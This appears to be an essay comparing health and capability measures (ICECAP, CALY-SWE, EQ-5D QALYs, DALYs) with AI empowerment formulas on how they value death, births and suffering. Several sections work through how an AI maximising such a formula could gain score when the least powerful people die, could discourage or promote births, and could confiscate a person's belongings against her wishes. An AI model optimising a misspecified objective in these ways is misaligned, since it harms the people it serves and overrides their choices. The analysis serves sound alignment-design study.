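The ICECAP scales set zero at "no capability", the state coded 11111. In *Valuing the ICECAP capability index for older people*, Coast, Flynn and colleagues (2008) assumed that death is a state of no capability. Flynn and colleagues kept the same anchors for ICECAP-A. They point out that death implies no capability but that a person with no capability is not necessarily dead, and they call the choice of zero a normative decision. ICECAP was meant partly to identify people in particularly poor states, whose needs are going unmet, and was not meant as a "super-QALY" for comparing length of life with broadly defined quality of life.

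In best-worst scaling, respondents never compare a life with being dead or a long life with a short one, so their answers cannot show whether the public thinks the state 11111 is better or worse than death.

Researchers on other projects, in social care and adolescent health, have kept zero at death. Flynn and colleagues discuss ways to do this and reject the simplest, which is to have respondents rank being dead among the other states. The statistical models for such rankings assume that everyone sometimes makes errors, but a person who would always choose life over death, however bad the life, makes none. Ideally, Flynn and colleagues would make length of life one of the attributes that respondents judge. They consider rescaling the values with a time trade-off second best.

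### Years of full capability

Analysts multiply ICECAP scores by years of life. Flynn and colleagues defend this by arguing that a person who has died has no capability, so the measure can count death as a loss. Someone with a score of 0.8 who dies ten years early loses the equivalent of eight years of full capability.

The measure runs into difficulty when a living person scores 0. Suppose a woman gives the lowest answer to all five questions and a treatment would let her live another twenty years in the same state. The treatment yields 20 × 0 = 0 years of full capability, so on this measure it is not worth paying for. But a service that raised each of her answers by one level would add 0.44 a year, more than the same step would add for almost anyone better off. An analyst who relied on the scale alone would therefore give high priority to services that improve her life, but none to a treatment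 that only extends it.

Few people give the lowest answer to everything, but the choice of zero also affects people further up the scale. Consider two treatments:

- Treatment A raises a patient's score from 0.5 to 0.75 for ten years, which yields 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 years of full capability.
- Treatment B gives a patient five more years of life at a score of 0.5, which yields 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

Suppose Treatment A raises a person's ICECAP score from 0.5 to 0.75 for 10 years, and Treatment B adds 5 years of life at 0.5. ICECAP scores both death and 11111, the state of no capability, at zero, so each treatment is worth 2.5 years at full capability. If the public instead valued a year at 11111 as 0.2 of a year at full capability, with death still at zero, the scores of 0.5 and 0.75 would become 0.6 and 0.8. Treatment A would then be worth 10 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 2 years, and Treatment B would be worth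 5 × 0.6 = 3 years. ICECAP therefore undervalues longer life relative to better life if people think 11111 is better than being dead, and overvalues it if they think 11111 is worse.

If hardly anyone dies in a trial, researchers can safely ignore how a measure accounts for death and added years, because nearly every comparison is between living people. It matters for care of the very old or the seriously ill, where treatments often change both how people live and how long.

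### The Swedish alternative

Researchers in Sweden have built CALY-SWE (Capability-Adjusted Life Years Sweden), a capability measure with its zero at death, for judging social programmes such as those that keep teenagers in school or improve conditions for people with disabilities. Swedish municipalities often judge such programmes only by costs and savings. Representatives of Swedish civil society organisations chose the measure's six attributes: health, social relations, finances and housing, occupation, security, and political and civil rights. For each attribute, people completely agree, partially agree or do not agree with a statement about their lives, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible states. A weight of 1 means enough capability for a flourishing life, and 0 means no lifetime at all.

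Meili, Mulhern and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting a value set for the Swedish Capability-Adjusted Life Years instrument (CALY-SWE)*, estimated the weights from an online survey of 1,697 adults in early 2022. Each respondent chose between pairs of described lives and also completed time trade-offs, stating how many years with full capability were as good as ten years in a worse state. To keep the survey short and simple, the researchers allowed only whole numbers of years from 1 to 10.

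The lowest weight a respondent could give was 0.1. Leaving aside a practice question, 25.4 per cent of valuations were at this floor before the researchers excluded any data. Respondents who thought a state was worth a tenth of full capability had to give the same answer as those who thought it was as bad as being dead, or worse. The researchers then discarded the time trade-off answers of the 20 per cent of respondents who had contradicted themselves most.

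There was also a problem at the top of the scale. The best state should have a weight of 1, because ten years with full capability are worth ten years with full capability. But respondents offered to give up a lot of time to escape even mild shortfalls. States three steps below the best averaged only 0.55, and a model that combined both kinds of answer put the best state at about 0.61. Meili and colleagues suspect that some of the data were poor. They stretched the scale upwards so that the best state scored 1, and also tried a model in which answers at the limits could stand for more extreme views. The last column of the table shows the value of spending a year in the best state instead of the worst, divided by the value of a year of life in the worst state.

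| Model | Worst state | Best state | Full improvement ÷ life in the worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of answer combined | 0.215 | 0.608 | 1.8 |
| Scale stretched so that the best state scores 1 | 0.216 | 1.001 | 3.6 |
| Answers at the limits also treated as possibly more extreme | 0.114 | 1.001 | 7.8 |

Meili and colleagues chose the last model. With the same answers, statistical choices alone change the value of improvements relative to survival for the worst-off by a factor of four. The worst state's weight is also positive partly because respondents could not give a weight below 0.1 and the model did not allow that state's weight to fall below zero.

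With death at zero, ten years in the worst state count as 1.14 capability-adjusted years on the Swedish scale, compared with none on the ICECAP scale. The Swedish scale also weighs survival against everything else it covers. Moving from no agreement to complete agreement on political and civil rights adds 0.086 capability-adjusted years per year lived, so giving twelve people full rights for a year counts for slightly more than giving one person an extra year of life at full capability.

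Meili and colleagues have doubts about both anchors. They think death is a natural comparator for severe ill health but may not be a morally acceptable one for very low capability. They see a similar ethical problem in ICECAP's choice to set zero at the worst capability state, because a person living in that state would have no capability-adjusted lifetime. They leave the question to future research.

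### Scoring the dead in bits

Channel-capacity empowerment naturally assigns death a value of zero. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) describes an agent with only one possible action. The world around it keeps changing, but its empowerment is zero over any time horizon because it cannot steer those changes. The same applies to a dead person, so an AI that added up a person's channel capacity year by year would count dead years as zero, as analysts do with ICECAP. Any added year of life in which the person had some power would therefore raise the total.

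Heitzig and Potham do not say how to score a dead person's goal-attainment power in the main text or appendices of their 2026 paper. One appendix mentions life expectancy, but only as something that might inform how the AI weighs a person's future power against their present power. The closest case is in an earlier version of the work, where they give someone in a permanent coma a score of zero bits because the only goal she can attain is staying alive.

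Zero is also the lowest score their full measure allows, since the current state always satisfies at least one possible goal. A dead person could score above zero, because the measure depends on how likely goals are to come about, and some come about without any action by the person who had them. Suppose a man dies while there is still an even chance that his granddaughter will study medicine. If the AI keeps both "she does" and "she does not" on his list of goals, his score after death is log₂(1 + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.58 bits. A designer would presumably want to rule this out.

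Suppose, then, that the dead score zero bits. Heitzig and Potham do not do the following calculation themselves, but it uses their formula for long-term power, L. Take one person with 3 bits of power each year, which is enough to attain any of eight goals for certain. Set the parameters ξ, η and ρ to 1, look ten years ahead and apply almost no discounting. The formula becomes

L = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), summing over years

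Each year alive at 3 bits adds 2⁻³ = 1/8 to the sum, and each dead year adds 2⁰ = 1.

| Life | Sum | L |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years alive | 10 × 1/8 = 1.25 | −0.32 |
| Five years alive, then five dead at zero bits | 5 × 1/8 + 5 × 1 = 5.625 | −2.49 |
| Five years alive, and the record stops at death | 5 × 1/8 = 0.625 | +0.68 |

The longer life scores higher, as it should, only if the measure counts the years after death. Otherwise the shorter life scores higher, and a one-year life would outscore a five-year one.

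Each added moment lowers L because the sum adds up shortfalls in power. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, disempowerment focus, requires that adding a final moment in which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing, and any real moment falls short of that. They chose this axiom because their main worry is people losing power, and they did not want gains to the most powerful to carry much weight. They also note that the AI could receive −2^(−ηP) as its reward at each moment, where P is everyone's combined power. This reward is always negative, so the AI gets a higher total if the sequence ends early, unless something worse follows.

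A careless designer could easily let the record of a person's power stop when they die. Simulations for training AI systems often end when a character dies. Heitzig and Potham also describe an alternative in which the AI first calculates each person's power over their lifetime and then combines the results across people, and it would be natural to end each lifetime at death.

One of the formulas they set aside would avoid the problem for a single person by adding up the bits themselves. Ten years alive then score 30, five years score 15, and years after death add nothing, whether or not anyone records them. They list this formula among those their axioms allow, but it violates disempowerment focus, because a moment of unlimited power would add an unlimited amount. It also fails in larger groups, where combined power can be negative. For sixteen people with 3 bits each, P = −log₂(16 × 1/8)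 = −1, so every further year again lowers the total.

### The DALY, which also counts losses

Health researchers have long used a measure with the same structure as Heitzig and Potham's sum. The World Health Organization reports the harm diseases do in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. The scale is the reverse of the QALY's, with a disability weight of 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as being dead, so more DALYs mean more harm. Every year that a person lives with an illness adds to the total, as every year with less than unlimited power adds to Heitzig and Potham's.

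With the parameters used above, the match is exact. If the person has an illness with a disability weight of 1/8, ten years alive come to 1.25 DALYs, and five years alive followed by five lost years come to 5.625. If the lost years were left out, the early death would come to only 0.625 and look like an improvement. These are the three sums in the table.

Researchers who use DALYs avoid the mistake by adding years of life lost to years lived with disability. They calculate years of life lost by comparing the age at death with a standard life expectancy. If people aged 60 can expect 25 more years, a death at 60 adds 25 DALYs. An AI with a model of the future would not need a standard life table, because it could compare how long the person is likely to live under each of its possible actions, but it would have to keep the person in the sum after death.

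The QALY handles unrecorded years more safely than a measure of losses does. It counts gains upwards from death, so a year that an analyst forgets to record gets zero, which is the right value for a year after death. A measure of losses records no loss for a forgotten year and so gives it the same score as a perfect year.

### People who leave the sum

Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people has the same feature. A second axiom requires that adding a person with unlimited power leaves combined power unchanged, so adding anyone else lowers it. With ξ at 1 and 3 bits for each living person, the results are:

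| Population | Combined power P (bits) |
|---|---|
| Two people alive | 2.00 |
| One alive, one dead and counted at zero bits | −0.17 |
| One alive, one dead and no longer counted | 3.00 |
| Three people alive, after a birth | 1.42 |

Removing a person from the population raises the total score, and the increase is largest when that person has the least power. Suppose one person has 3 bits of power and another has 1. Their combined score is 0.68. Removing the stronger person raises it to 1, while removing the weaker one raises it to 3. If the AI's list of people could shrink, the score would therefore rise most when the least powerful disappeared, even though the formula was designed to protect them.

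Heitzig and Potham's equations use a single set of people throughout, which suggests that people are still counted after they die. This solves the problem of how to treat deaths, but not births. If the AI started counting children when they were born, each child would add a shortfall for every year of life and a full unit of shortfall for every year after death, so the AI would have a reason to discourage births. If it instead counted everyone who might ever be born, at zero bits until birth, each person never born would count as a loss, and it would have a reason to promote as many births as possible. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that using their measure on a very large scale is likely to raise questions about population ethics and who counts as human. Health economists seldom face these questions when they appraise a treatment, because they compare outcomes for the same group of patients.

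### Withholding the means of self-harm

If the dead stay in the sum at zero bits, an AI that follows the formula has a strong reason to keep people alive. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to weigh the power a person gains from having something dangerous against the power they would lose if they were harmed. It would provide the means of self-harm only if it believed the person would most probably not use them for that purpose, and it would be even less willing to provide the means of harming others. Heitzig and Potham offer this as a hypothesis in their 2026 paper, without formal analysis, and nobody has tested it on real people.

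The earlier version contains a worked example of a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives a person slightly more power because she can bring about one more thing. Suppose she can already attain 100 goals, the AI discounts the future by 1 per cent per step, and the pill adds v goals, where v is less than 1. The AI provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it in any one step is below about v in a million.

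The limit is so strict because the formula makes the gain from extra goals small and the loss from a coma large and lasting. Going from 100 goals to 100 + v reduces her yearly shortfall from 1/100 to 1/(100 + v), a gain of only about v/10,000. A coma raises the shortfall from about 1/100 to 1 and keeps it there for a discounted future worth 99 steps.

The arithmetic of the pill example also applies to motorcycling, mountaineering and an old man's wish to go on living alone after a fall. If each step is a year and death is scored like the coma, an activity that doubled the number of goals a person could attain, from 100 to 200, would be acceptable only if its yearly risk of death were below about 1 in 19,600. Even if the activity gave that person unlimited power, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 9,800, because the activity could remove no more than the 1/100 shortfall they started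 with. For someone who can already attain 1,000 goals, the limit for unlimited power falls to about 1 in 99,000, so the AI would let freer people take less risk to gain more freedom.

Part of this strictness comes from the example's endless future, in which nobody dies of old age. If the person has about forty years ahead of her, the highest risk of death that unlimited power could justify rises to about 1 in 4,000. The limit is higher when outcomes are measured in years of full capability. For someone near full capability with the same forty years ahead, a rise in enjoyment from "quite a lot" to "a lot" adds 0.027 a year, which outweighs a yearly risk of death of up to about 1 in 1,500 (0.027 ÷ 40). So a modest gain in enjoyment on the ICECAP scale justifies more risk than any gain in freedom would under the empowerment formula with these settings. Different parameters would change the limits,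 but the designers would be choosing those parameters for everyone.

Neither calculation includes a person's right to decide for herself. This does less damage in health care, because a service uses QALYs or ICECAP scores to choose which treatments to offer, and a competent adult can still refuse one. The AI would apply its formula to each decision about each person. In the coma example, it can take the pill away from someone who already has it, and the formula treats confiscating something the same as never providing it.

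Most people would want an assistant to hesitate before giving a lethal drug to someone in despair, and to help an experienced climber plan a dangerous route. The risk of death may be the same in both cases, but the two people differ in what they want and whether they would still want it next month. A goal-agnostic AI has no information about these preferences and does not try to infer them.

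## Suffering: values below zero, missing attributes and the end of life

Some people would rather die than stay alive in their current state. A measure can reflect this only if a living person can score lower than a dead one. QALY weights can fall below zero, but ICECAP scores, channel-capacity empowerment and the full version of goal-attainment power cannot. The measures can therefore differ on whether prolonging a life of severe pain does any good.

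### How a health weight falls below zero

In an ordinary time trade-off, the worst a respondent can say about ten years in a poor state is that they are worth no time at all in full health, which gives a weight of 0. Someone who would rather die at once than live those ten years needs a different question. Rowen, Mukuria and Bray (2023), in *UK valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, describe the method used for the new UK weights, the composite time trade-off, whose values run from 1 down to −1. When a respondent thinks a state is worse than being dead, the interviewer puts ten years of full health in front of it. She then compares this twenty-year life with a shorter one spent entirely in full health. If she finds six healthy years just as good, the weight v of the state follows from

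10 + 10v = 6, so v = −0.4

In effect, she would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. If she would give up all ten healthy years, the weight is −1, the lowest the task can record.

People disagree about which states are worse than dead, so the lowest average in the table is well above −1. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* puts the worst state, coded 55555, at −0.567. A person in this state cannot walk about, wash, dress or carry on their usual activities, and has extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression. A year in this state and a year in full health add up to 0.433 QALY, less than the 1 QALY from the healthy year alone.

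*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports that the new weights for all 3,125 states have a mean of 0.322 and a variance of 0.084. If the weights followed a bell curve, about 13 per cent of the states would be below zero. This estimate is probably close, because the same method gives 33 per cent for the old three-level table, where the true figure is slightly over a third.

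Few people are in these states at any one time. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied three sets of weights to the answers of adults in a national health survey:

| Set of weights | Lowest weight | States below zero | Adults surveyed who score below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, three levels, from interviews in the 1990s | −0.594 | Just over a third | 1.5% |
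| England, five levels, published in 2018 | −0.285 | 5% | 0.7% |
| UK, five levels, used by NICE since August 2026 | −0.567 | About 13% (estimate) | 1.2% |

The first row uses the 2014 survey and the other rows use the 2017 survey. The survey covers only private households, so it leaves out people in care homes, many of whom are in poor health.

Even when the weights of bad states are positive, they determine how relief from suffering compares with added years. Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new weights, which are higher than the old ones for most patients, especially the sickest, so that relieving their suffering produces fewer QALYs. The QALY gains from cancer treatments, which mainly extend life, rose by an average of 12.5 per cent. For 11 treatments that improved life without lengthening it, the gains fell by 37.5 per cent and the cost per QALY rose by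 61.4 per cent. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the conditions these 11 treat include migraine, ulcerative colitis and several skin diseases. NICE acknowledges that the change could put people with some chronic and disabling conditions at a disadvantage.

### The dispute over negative answers

Critics have long doubted whether answers below zero are comparable with answers above it. In the interviews of the 1990s, respondents who thought a state was worse than being dead had to choose between dying at once and a ten-year life that began in that state and ended in full health. Suppose a woman judged dying at once to be as good as four years in the state followed by six healthy ones. If v is the value of a year in the state, then 4v + 6 = 0, so v = −1.5. Someone who would tolerate only three months in the state would give it a value of −39. A few such answers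 would have dominated the average, so the researchers compressed the negative values to fit between 0 and −1. The woman's −1.5 became −0.6, which no longer corresponds to the years she was willing to trade.

The composite method needs no such compression, but it still uses different questions for values above and below zero. For the worst states, respondents have to imagine twenty years instead of ten. The calculation also assumes that ten healthy years are worth the same whatever comes after them, but a person who dreads a miserable end may value them less. Rowen and colleagues tried to improve the data by excluding answers that respondents marked for reconsideration. Their statistical model also allows for respondents at the −1 limit whose true values are lower, much as the model for the Swedish CALY-SWE measure did at its own lower limit.

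Cheng and colleagues applied the two five-level tables to the same answers from the same people. Across the whole sample, the average weights differed by only 0.006. Among the 159 people who described their health as very bad, the average was 0.313 with the England weights and 0.243 with the UK weights. For everyone with a severe or extreme problem in at least one area, the UK weights averaged 0.060 lower, and pain alone accounted for 0.054 of this difference. The choice of study therefore matters little for ordinary health but much more for severe pain, which a measure of suffering most needs to get right.

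NICE never adopted the England weights, because independent reviewers had criticised some of the interviews and how the researchers handled inconsistent answers. Those criticisms are still contested. Cheng and colleagues point out that there is no external standard for judging which set is more accurate.

Worse-than-dead values would raise an ethical problem even if the answers behind them were perfectly reliable. Suppose a man is in state 55555 and wants to go on living. A treatment that keeps him alive for another year counts as a loss of 0.567 QALY, even if it costs nothing, because members of the public have imagined his state and judged it worse than death. In the thesis *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, which includes a paper called "The QALY is ableist", Schneider objects that worse-than-dead values have unethical implications.

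Replacing all negative weights with zero would avoid counting longer survival in those states as harm, but it would also weaken the case for relieving the worst suffering. A treatment that raises a patient from −0.567 to 0.3 gains 0.867 QALYs a year, but with a floor at zero it would gain only 0.3. An analyst who wants to give relief its full value has to accept that prolonging the same state may count as harm, or use one scale for relief and another for survival.

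### ICECAP-A has no question about pain

ICECAP-A omits health by design, so pain affects the score only through the five attributes, of which enjoyment is the closest to it. A person who feels numb and a person in agony can both truthfully answer that they cannot have any enjoyment and pleasure, and both lose the same number of points. On the UK tariff, falling from the top answer to the bottom one lowers the score by about 0.18 (0.1811 + 0.0026).

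Consider a retired teacher with severe nerve pain who can no longer take pleasure in anything. She has a devoted family, feels secure in many areas of her life, and can still be independent and achieve things in many ways. Her answers are 34331, which score

0.1915 + 0.2276 + 0.1560 + 0.1588 − 0.0026 = 0.73

A person with no pain who has a little of each capability (22222) scores only 0.44. Keeping the teacher alive for ten more years in the same condition would be worth 7.3 years of full capability.

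Pain this bad often ruins sleep, work and company, so supporters of ICECAP-A could reply that few people who have it would keep so much security and independence. But the older adults with knee pain in the exercise trial scored 0.89 on average, so pain bad enough to treat can leave the score high.

Al-Janabi and colleagues left health out because they worried about double counting. That worry applies to the effects of pain on a person's life, but not to the feeling itself. The teacher would want her pain to stop even if that made no difference to what she could do.

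### A painkiller or a lamp

Measures that count options overlook suffering for another reason. Suppose a woman can bring about any of four outcomes for certain, which gives her 2 bits of power. An AI assistant can fit one switch in her room, connected either to a lamp or to an implant that turns off her pain. Either switch doubles her outcomes to eight and raises her power to 3 bits. If the AI maximised option-counting empowerment, it would have no reason to choose the implant over the lamp.

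The table compares her situation with some others, assuming that pain does not affect what she can do. It uses Heitzig and Potham's setting of ζ = 2 and counts each combination of an outcome and the state of her pain or lamp as one goal.

| Situation | Channel-capacity empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Never in pain | 2 | 2 |
| Always in pain | 2 | 2 |
| In pain half the time, at random | 2 | 1 |
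| Can turn her pain on and off | 3 | 3 |
| Can turn a lamp on and off | 3 | 3 |

Unavoidable pain does not lower her score on either measure. Goal-attainment power is lower in the third row because she has only a one-half chance of achieving each of the eight combinations, which gives log₂(8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit. An AI using this measure would therefore treat constant pain as an improvement on intermittent pain, and as large an improvement as constant relief.

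A healthy person who acquires a device for causing herself pain also gains a bit on these measures, though she would never use it, just as nobody would choose the dreadful options in Sen's objection to counting. The woman with the implant, by contrast, would almost certainly turn her pain off, so an AI that gave people control over everything around them would also relieve a good deal of suffering. The problem arises when the AI cannot do everything and must decide what to do first.

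### Where pain reduces power

A defender of empowerment can answer that real pain affects what people can do. Someone in agony sleeps badly, cannot concentrate and makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's formula allows for mistakes, so it should reflect these effects. If pain reduces the number of goals that a patient can attain for certain from eight to two, her empowerment falls by 2 bits, and an AI would have a strong reason to treat the pain.

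This answer covers much of the pain that doctors treat, such as arthritis that keeps people indoors, migraine that sends them to bed and cancer pain that keeps them awake. It does not cover pain that is intense but short. Changing the dressing on a burn without an anaesthetic may be agonising for ten minutes but make almost no difference to what the patient can do next week. The answer also does not cover the pain of people who carry on with their work and families despite it, because the formula scores them almost as if they had no pain.

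The answer fails completely for people who have little power left to lose. A patient who is conscious and in pain but cannot move or communicate may have no influence over anything. Her score is then zero bits, the same as for a painless coma, and the same as for death if the designer counts the dead at zero bits.

Treatment can also reduce power, since many strong painkillers cause drowsiness. Suppose a man in pain can attain four goals, and a drug that stops the pain makes him so drowsy that he can attain only three. The drug lowers his power from 2 bits to 1.58, so an AI that followed the formula would advise him not to take it. He might gladly give up the fourth goal to be free of pain, but the formula cannot reflect that preference.

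### Ten painful years or two comfortable ones

The differences between the scales matter most when relief shortens life. Suppose one treatment would give a patient ten more years of severe pain, and another would give her two comfortable years before she died. In pain, her ICECAP-A answers would be 22221 and she would have 1 bit of power. In comfort, her answers would be 33333 and she would have 3 bits.

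The two ICECAP-A profiles score 0.370 and 0.849, so the totals are:

ten painful years: 10 × 0.370 = 3.70 years of full capability

two comfortable years: 2 × 0.849 = 1.70

For Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure, L, take the same simple settings as in the comparison of longer and shorter lives, with a ten-year horizon and a dead person kept in the sum at zero bits:

ten painful years: L = −log₂(10 × 1/2) = −2.32

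two comfortable years: L = −log₂(2 × 1/8 + 8 × 1) = −3.04

A higher figure is better, so both measures rank the long painful life first. Adding up her bits year by year gives the same ranking, 10 to 6.

If her painful years were in state 55555 and her comfortable years had a weight of 0.811, the average that Cheng and colleagues found among people who called their health "fair", the short life would have far more QALYs. But 55555 involves much more than pain. People in the survey who described their health as very bad had an average weight of 0.243, and if her painful years had that weight, the long life would come out ahead on QALYs too.

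| Measure | Ten painful years | Two comfortable years | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of full capability (ICECAP-A) | 3.70 | 1.70 | Long life |
| Long-term power, L | −2.32 | −3.04 | Long life |
| QALYs, painful years in state 55555 | −5.67 | 1.62 | Short life |
| QALYs, painful years at the average for very bad health | 2.43 | 1.62 | Long life |

A low positive weight can be enough to change the choice. The short life yields more QALYs whenever the weight of the painful years is below 0.162 (1.62 ÷ 10). It also comes out ahead on ICECAP-A when the painful years score below 0.17, which requires the lowest answer to at least three of the five questions. Under the empowerment formula, her empowerment in those years would have to fall below 0.28 bits, which means she could attain little more than one goal.

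These thresholds respond to different things. Worse pain lowers the QALY weight directly. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, an article from the health economics research organisation OHE, reports that pain has the largest influence of the five EQ-5D areas in the new UK table. But if the patient's pain became twice as bad and she could still do the same things, her ICECAP-A score and her power would not change.

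The QALY may give the wrong answer. A mother of young children might accept severe pain to have ten years with them, and the negative weight for state 55555 comes from people who have probably never been in it. If she is competent to decide, her doctor can ask her. A health service still has to choose which treatments to pay for, and for that purpose the capability and empowerment results look less attractive. OHE reports that when researchers ask how society should treat people near the end of life, many respondents put improving quality of life ahead of extending it. Their answers do not show what a particular patient would want, but they count against measures that favour survival however severe the pain.

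### A questionnaire for the end of life

The ICECAP researchers gave suffering some attention in a separate questionnaire for people approaching death, the ICECAP Supportive Care Measure (ICECAP-SCM). Sutton and Coast (2014) presented it in *Development of a supportive care measure for economic evaluation of end-of-life care*. They interviewed 23 older people, some living at home in ordinary health, some in residential care and some receiving palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of cure. The interviewer asked whether they had lost someone close, what had been good or bad about how that person died, and what would matter to them at the end of their own lives.

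Participants in all three groups raised similar concerns, which Sutton and Coast sorted into eight categories. They tested these in second interviews with 12 of the participants and made several changes. They split "suffering" into two attributes after people distinguished bodily pain from distress. An 83-year-old woman in palliative care thought that doctors could now relieve pain, and that the emotional side was harder, especially with nobody to talk to. Sutton and Coast dropped "maintaining identity" because it confused people and seemed to depend on dignity and choice. They changed "love and affection" to being with people who care, so that it would also suit someone without a family who was dying in a hospice.

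The final questionnaire has seven attributes:

- Choice: being able to make decisions about one's life and care
- Love and affection: being able to be with people who care
- Physical suffering: experiencing significant physical discomfort
- Emotional suffering: experiencing distress or worry
- Dignity: being able to keep one's dignity and self-respect, which for one woman meant "being clean, number one"
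- Support: being able to have the help one needs
- Preparation: having had the opportunity to make the preparations one wants, such as putting money matters in order or saying goodbye

Each attribute has four levels, most of which describe how much of the time something is true. For choice, the top level is "most of the time", because participants thought it unrealistic for a dying person to make every decision. People can probably report frequency more easily than severity, but their answers can mislead. A patient with steady, tolerable discomfort may report more suffering than one who is comfortable for most of the day but has an hour of agony.

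The two questions on suffering also ask what the patient experiences, whereas most of the others ask what she is able to have or do. Strictly, the suffering questions record functionings. A man who refuses morphine because he wants a clear head when his daughter visits has the capability to be free of pain, but he gives the same answer as a man whose hospice has run out of morphine. Few people suffer by choice, so the difference will seldom affect a trial. But for those who refuse relief, the questionnaire does not record the kind of freedom that Sen illustrated by comparing fasting with starving.

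### What the public values and what hospices can use

For *Values for the ICECAP-Supportive Care Measure (ICECAP-SCM) for use in economic evaluation* (2017), Huynh, Coast and colleagues surveyed 6,020 members of the public online in June 2013. Respondents completed best-worst scaling tasks, which were also used for ICECAP-A, and chose between whole descriptions of the end of life. The researchers produced two tariffs. One uses only the best-worst answers and adds up a separate value for each attribute. The other uses both kinds of answer and lets the value of one attribute depend on the level of another. Such a tariff could reflect, for example, that company means less to somebody in too much pain to talk, which the ICECAP-A tariff cannot do.

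Like the other ICECAP tariffs, these assign zero to having no capability. Adding suffering to the questionnaire therefore changes which lives score lowest, but gives no life a score below zero. A patient in constant physical and emotional distress, who is also at the lowest level on every other attribute, scores 0.

Most of the people who supplied the values were not dying. Coast (2014), in *Strategies for the economic evaluation of end of life care*, gives a reason this could matter more here than for other measures. Public values help guard against adaptation, but everyone dies only once, and people with little time left may have good reasons to change their priorities in ways that healthy people find hard to imagine. Huynh and colleagues recommend further studies with people at the end of life. Those studies would have to be short, and Coast expects that doctors and ethics committees may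 be reluctant to allow even a simple task.

In *Assessing the capability to experience a 'good death'*, Kinghorn and Coast (2018) also checked the list of attributes by interviewing 20 experts in economics, philosophy, psychology, nursing and medicine. They asked the experts what mattered at the end of life before showing them the seven attributes. The answers included open acknowledgement that the patient was dying, emotional and spiritual support, and a say in where to die. Kinghorn and Coast concluded that the seven attributes covered all these concerns and that the questionnaire was practical to use. But Coast helped create the questionnaire and worked on both of these later studies, so confirmation from other researchers would be stronger evidence.

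Evidence from hospices is more limited. Kinghorn and Coast cite a study in which patients could complete the questionnaire, but most of them had cancer. People dying of heart failure or dementia often decline differently and may find it harder to answer. The interviews used to develop the questionnaire also left groups out, since all the participants were older English speakers and none came from an ethnic minority.

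When patients are too ill to answer, someone else has to answer for them. Coast warns that these proxies may disagree. A relative may be exhausted or grieving, and patients often hide their distress from the people they love. A day nurse may see a patient whose pain is under control, while the night nurse sees the same patient suffering.

### The opportunity for a good death

Coast argues that economists should judge end-of-life care by whether it gives people the opportunity for a good death. She adapts Sen's fasting example to explain what she means by opportunity. Two people die without hospice care. One lives near a hospice but prefers to be looked after by his family. The other has no family and would have gone to a hospice, but there is none nearby. A study of the services they used would show no difference between them, although only the first had a choice.

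Her first objection to the QALY is that care for the dying has aims besides better health. Gains in health and survival are unlikely to capture everything that makes a death good, and they capture even less of what matters to the family. She adds that the QALY takes no account of choice. Suppose one service automatically gives dying patients life-prolonging treatment, and another allows them to decline it and die with dignity. As long as the extra time has a positive weight, the first service produces more QALYs, even if some patients did not want the treatment.

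Not every health economist accepts this. Coast discusses Jeff Round's view that care for the dying should compete with other care on the health it produces. On this view, counting the benefits to relatives could divert money from patients who have nobody close to them. Sutton and Coast mention the suspicion that a broader measure is a "somewhat underhand" way of making end-of-life care look cost-effective. They answer that most of what their participants wanted lies outside health, so a measure of health alone would miss it. Their interviews support this but do not show how much a good death is worth compared with a hip replacement for someone else, which a health service with one budget also needs to know.

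An empowerment measure would capture some parts of a good death better than others. It would capture preparation fairly well, because a will or a conversation about funeral plans makes a person's goals more likely to be met. But it would give having a daughter at the bedside no more weight than having the window open. And as a dying person loses power, the number of goals she can attain may hardly differ between a frightened death and a peaceful one.

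### How time counts when little is left

ICECAP-SCM scores are difficult to combine with length of life. Coast points out that dying need not be a loss of capability, although analysts treat it as one when they use ICECAP-A, and that when and how a person dies may be part of what makes the death good. She concludes that the treatment of time needs a "fundamental rethink".

Suppose a hospice team raises a patient's ICECAP-SCM score from 0.4 to 0.8 for the last two weeks of life. Multiplying the gain by time gives a benefit of 0.4 × 2/52 = 0.015 years of full capability. If the health service valued a year of full capability at £30,000, it would pay only about £460 for this improvement, even though it could be the difference between a terrible death and a good one.

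Multiplying the score by time also favours slow deaths. Twelve weeks at a score of 0.4 come to 0.092 years, while two weeks at 0.9 come to 0.035. Yet participants in the original interviews wanted to avoid a long or lingering death, and an 81-year-old man said of his own, "let's hope it's quick". The final questionnaire has no question about how long dying takes, so nothing in the score offsets this advantage.

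Analysts could instead give each death a single score, whatever its length. This would remove the reward for delay, but it would leave no way to compare better dying with longer life. For that comparison, they would need to know how many months of ordinary life people would give up for a good death, which is a different question from which features of a death are best and worst. Coast mentions that it could help to value whole pathways of care instead of adding up moments, as the economist Charles Normand suggested. She also suggests including the time spent dying among the features to be valued.

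Using ICECAP-SCM alongside ICECAP-A, as its developers intend, raises further difficulties. Both questionnaires cover love and control over one's life, so adding their scores together would count these twice. An analyst who switched from one to the other would need to know when the end of life begins. Doctors sometimes ask themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died within 12 months, but Coast considers the evidence for this test poor, and many people die unexpectedly.

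She raises one possibility that does not require multiplying by time. A death might count as minimally acceptable if the person had at least a little of each of the seven capabilities, and a service could give priority to people who would otherwise have none.

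## Maximum, enough or fair shares: what to do with the scores

An ICECAP score or a number of bits measures how well off somebody is, but decision-makers also need a rule for using such numbers. Health economists usually add up the gains and choose the option with the largest total. Sen's approach doesn't require this. In *Should the capability approach be applied in health economics?* (2008), Coast, Smith and Lorgelly argued that a health service need not maximise capability, and that equality and a decent minimum for everyone deserved study as alternatives.

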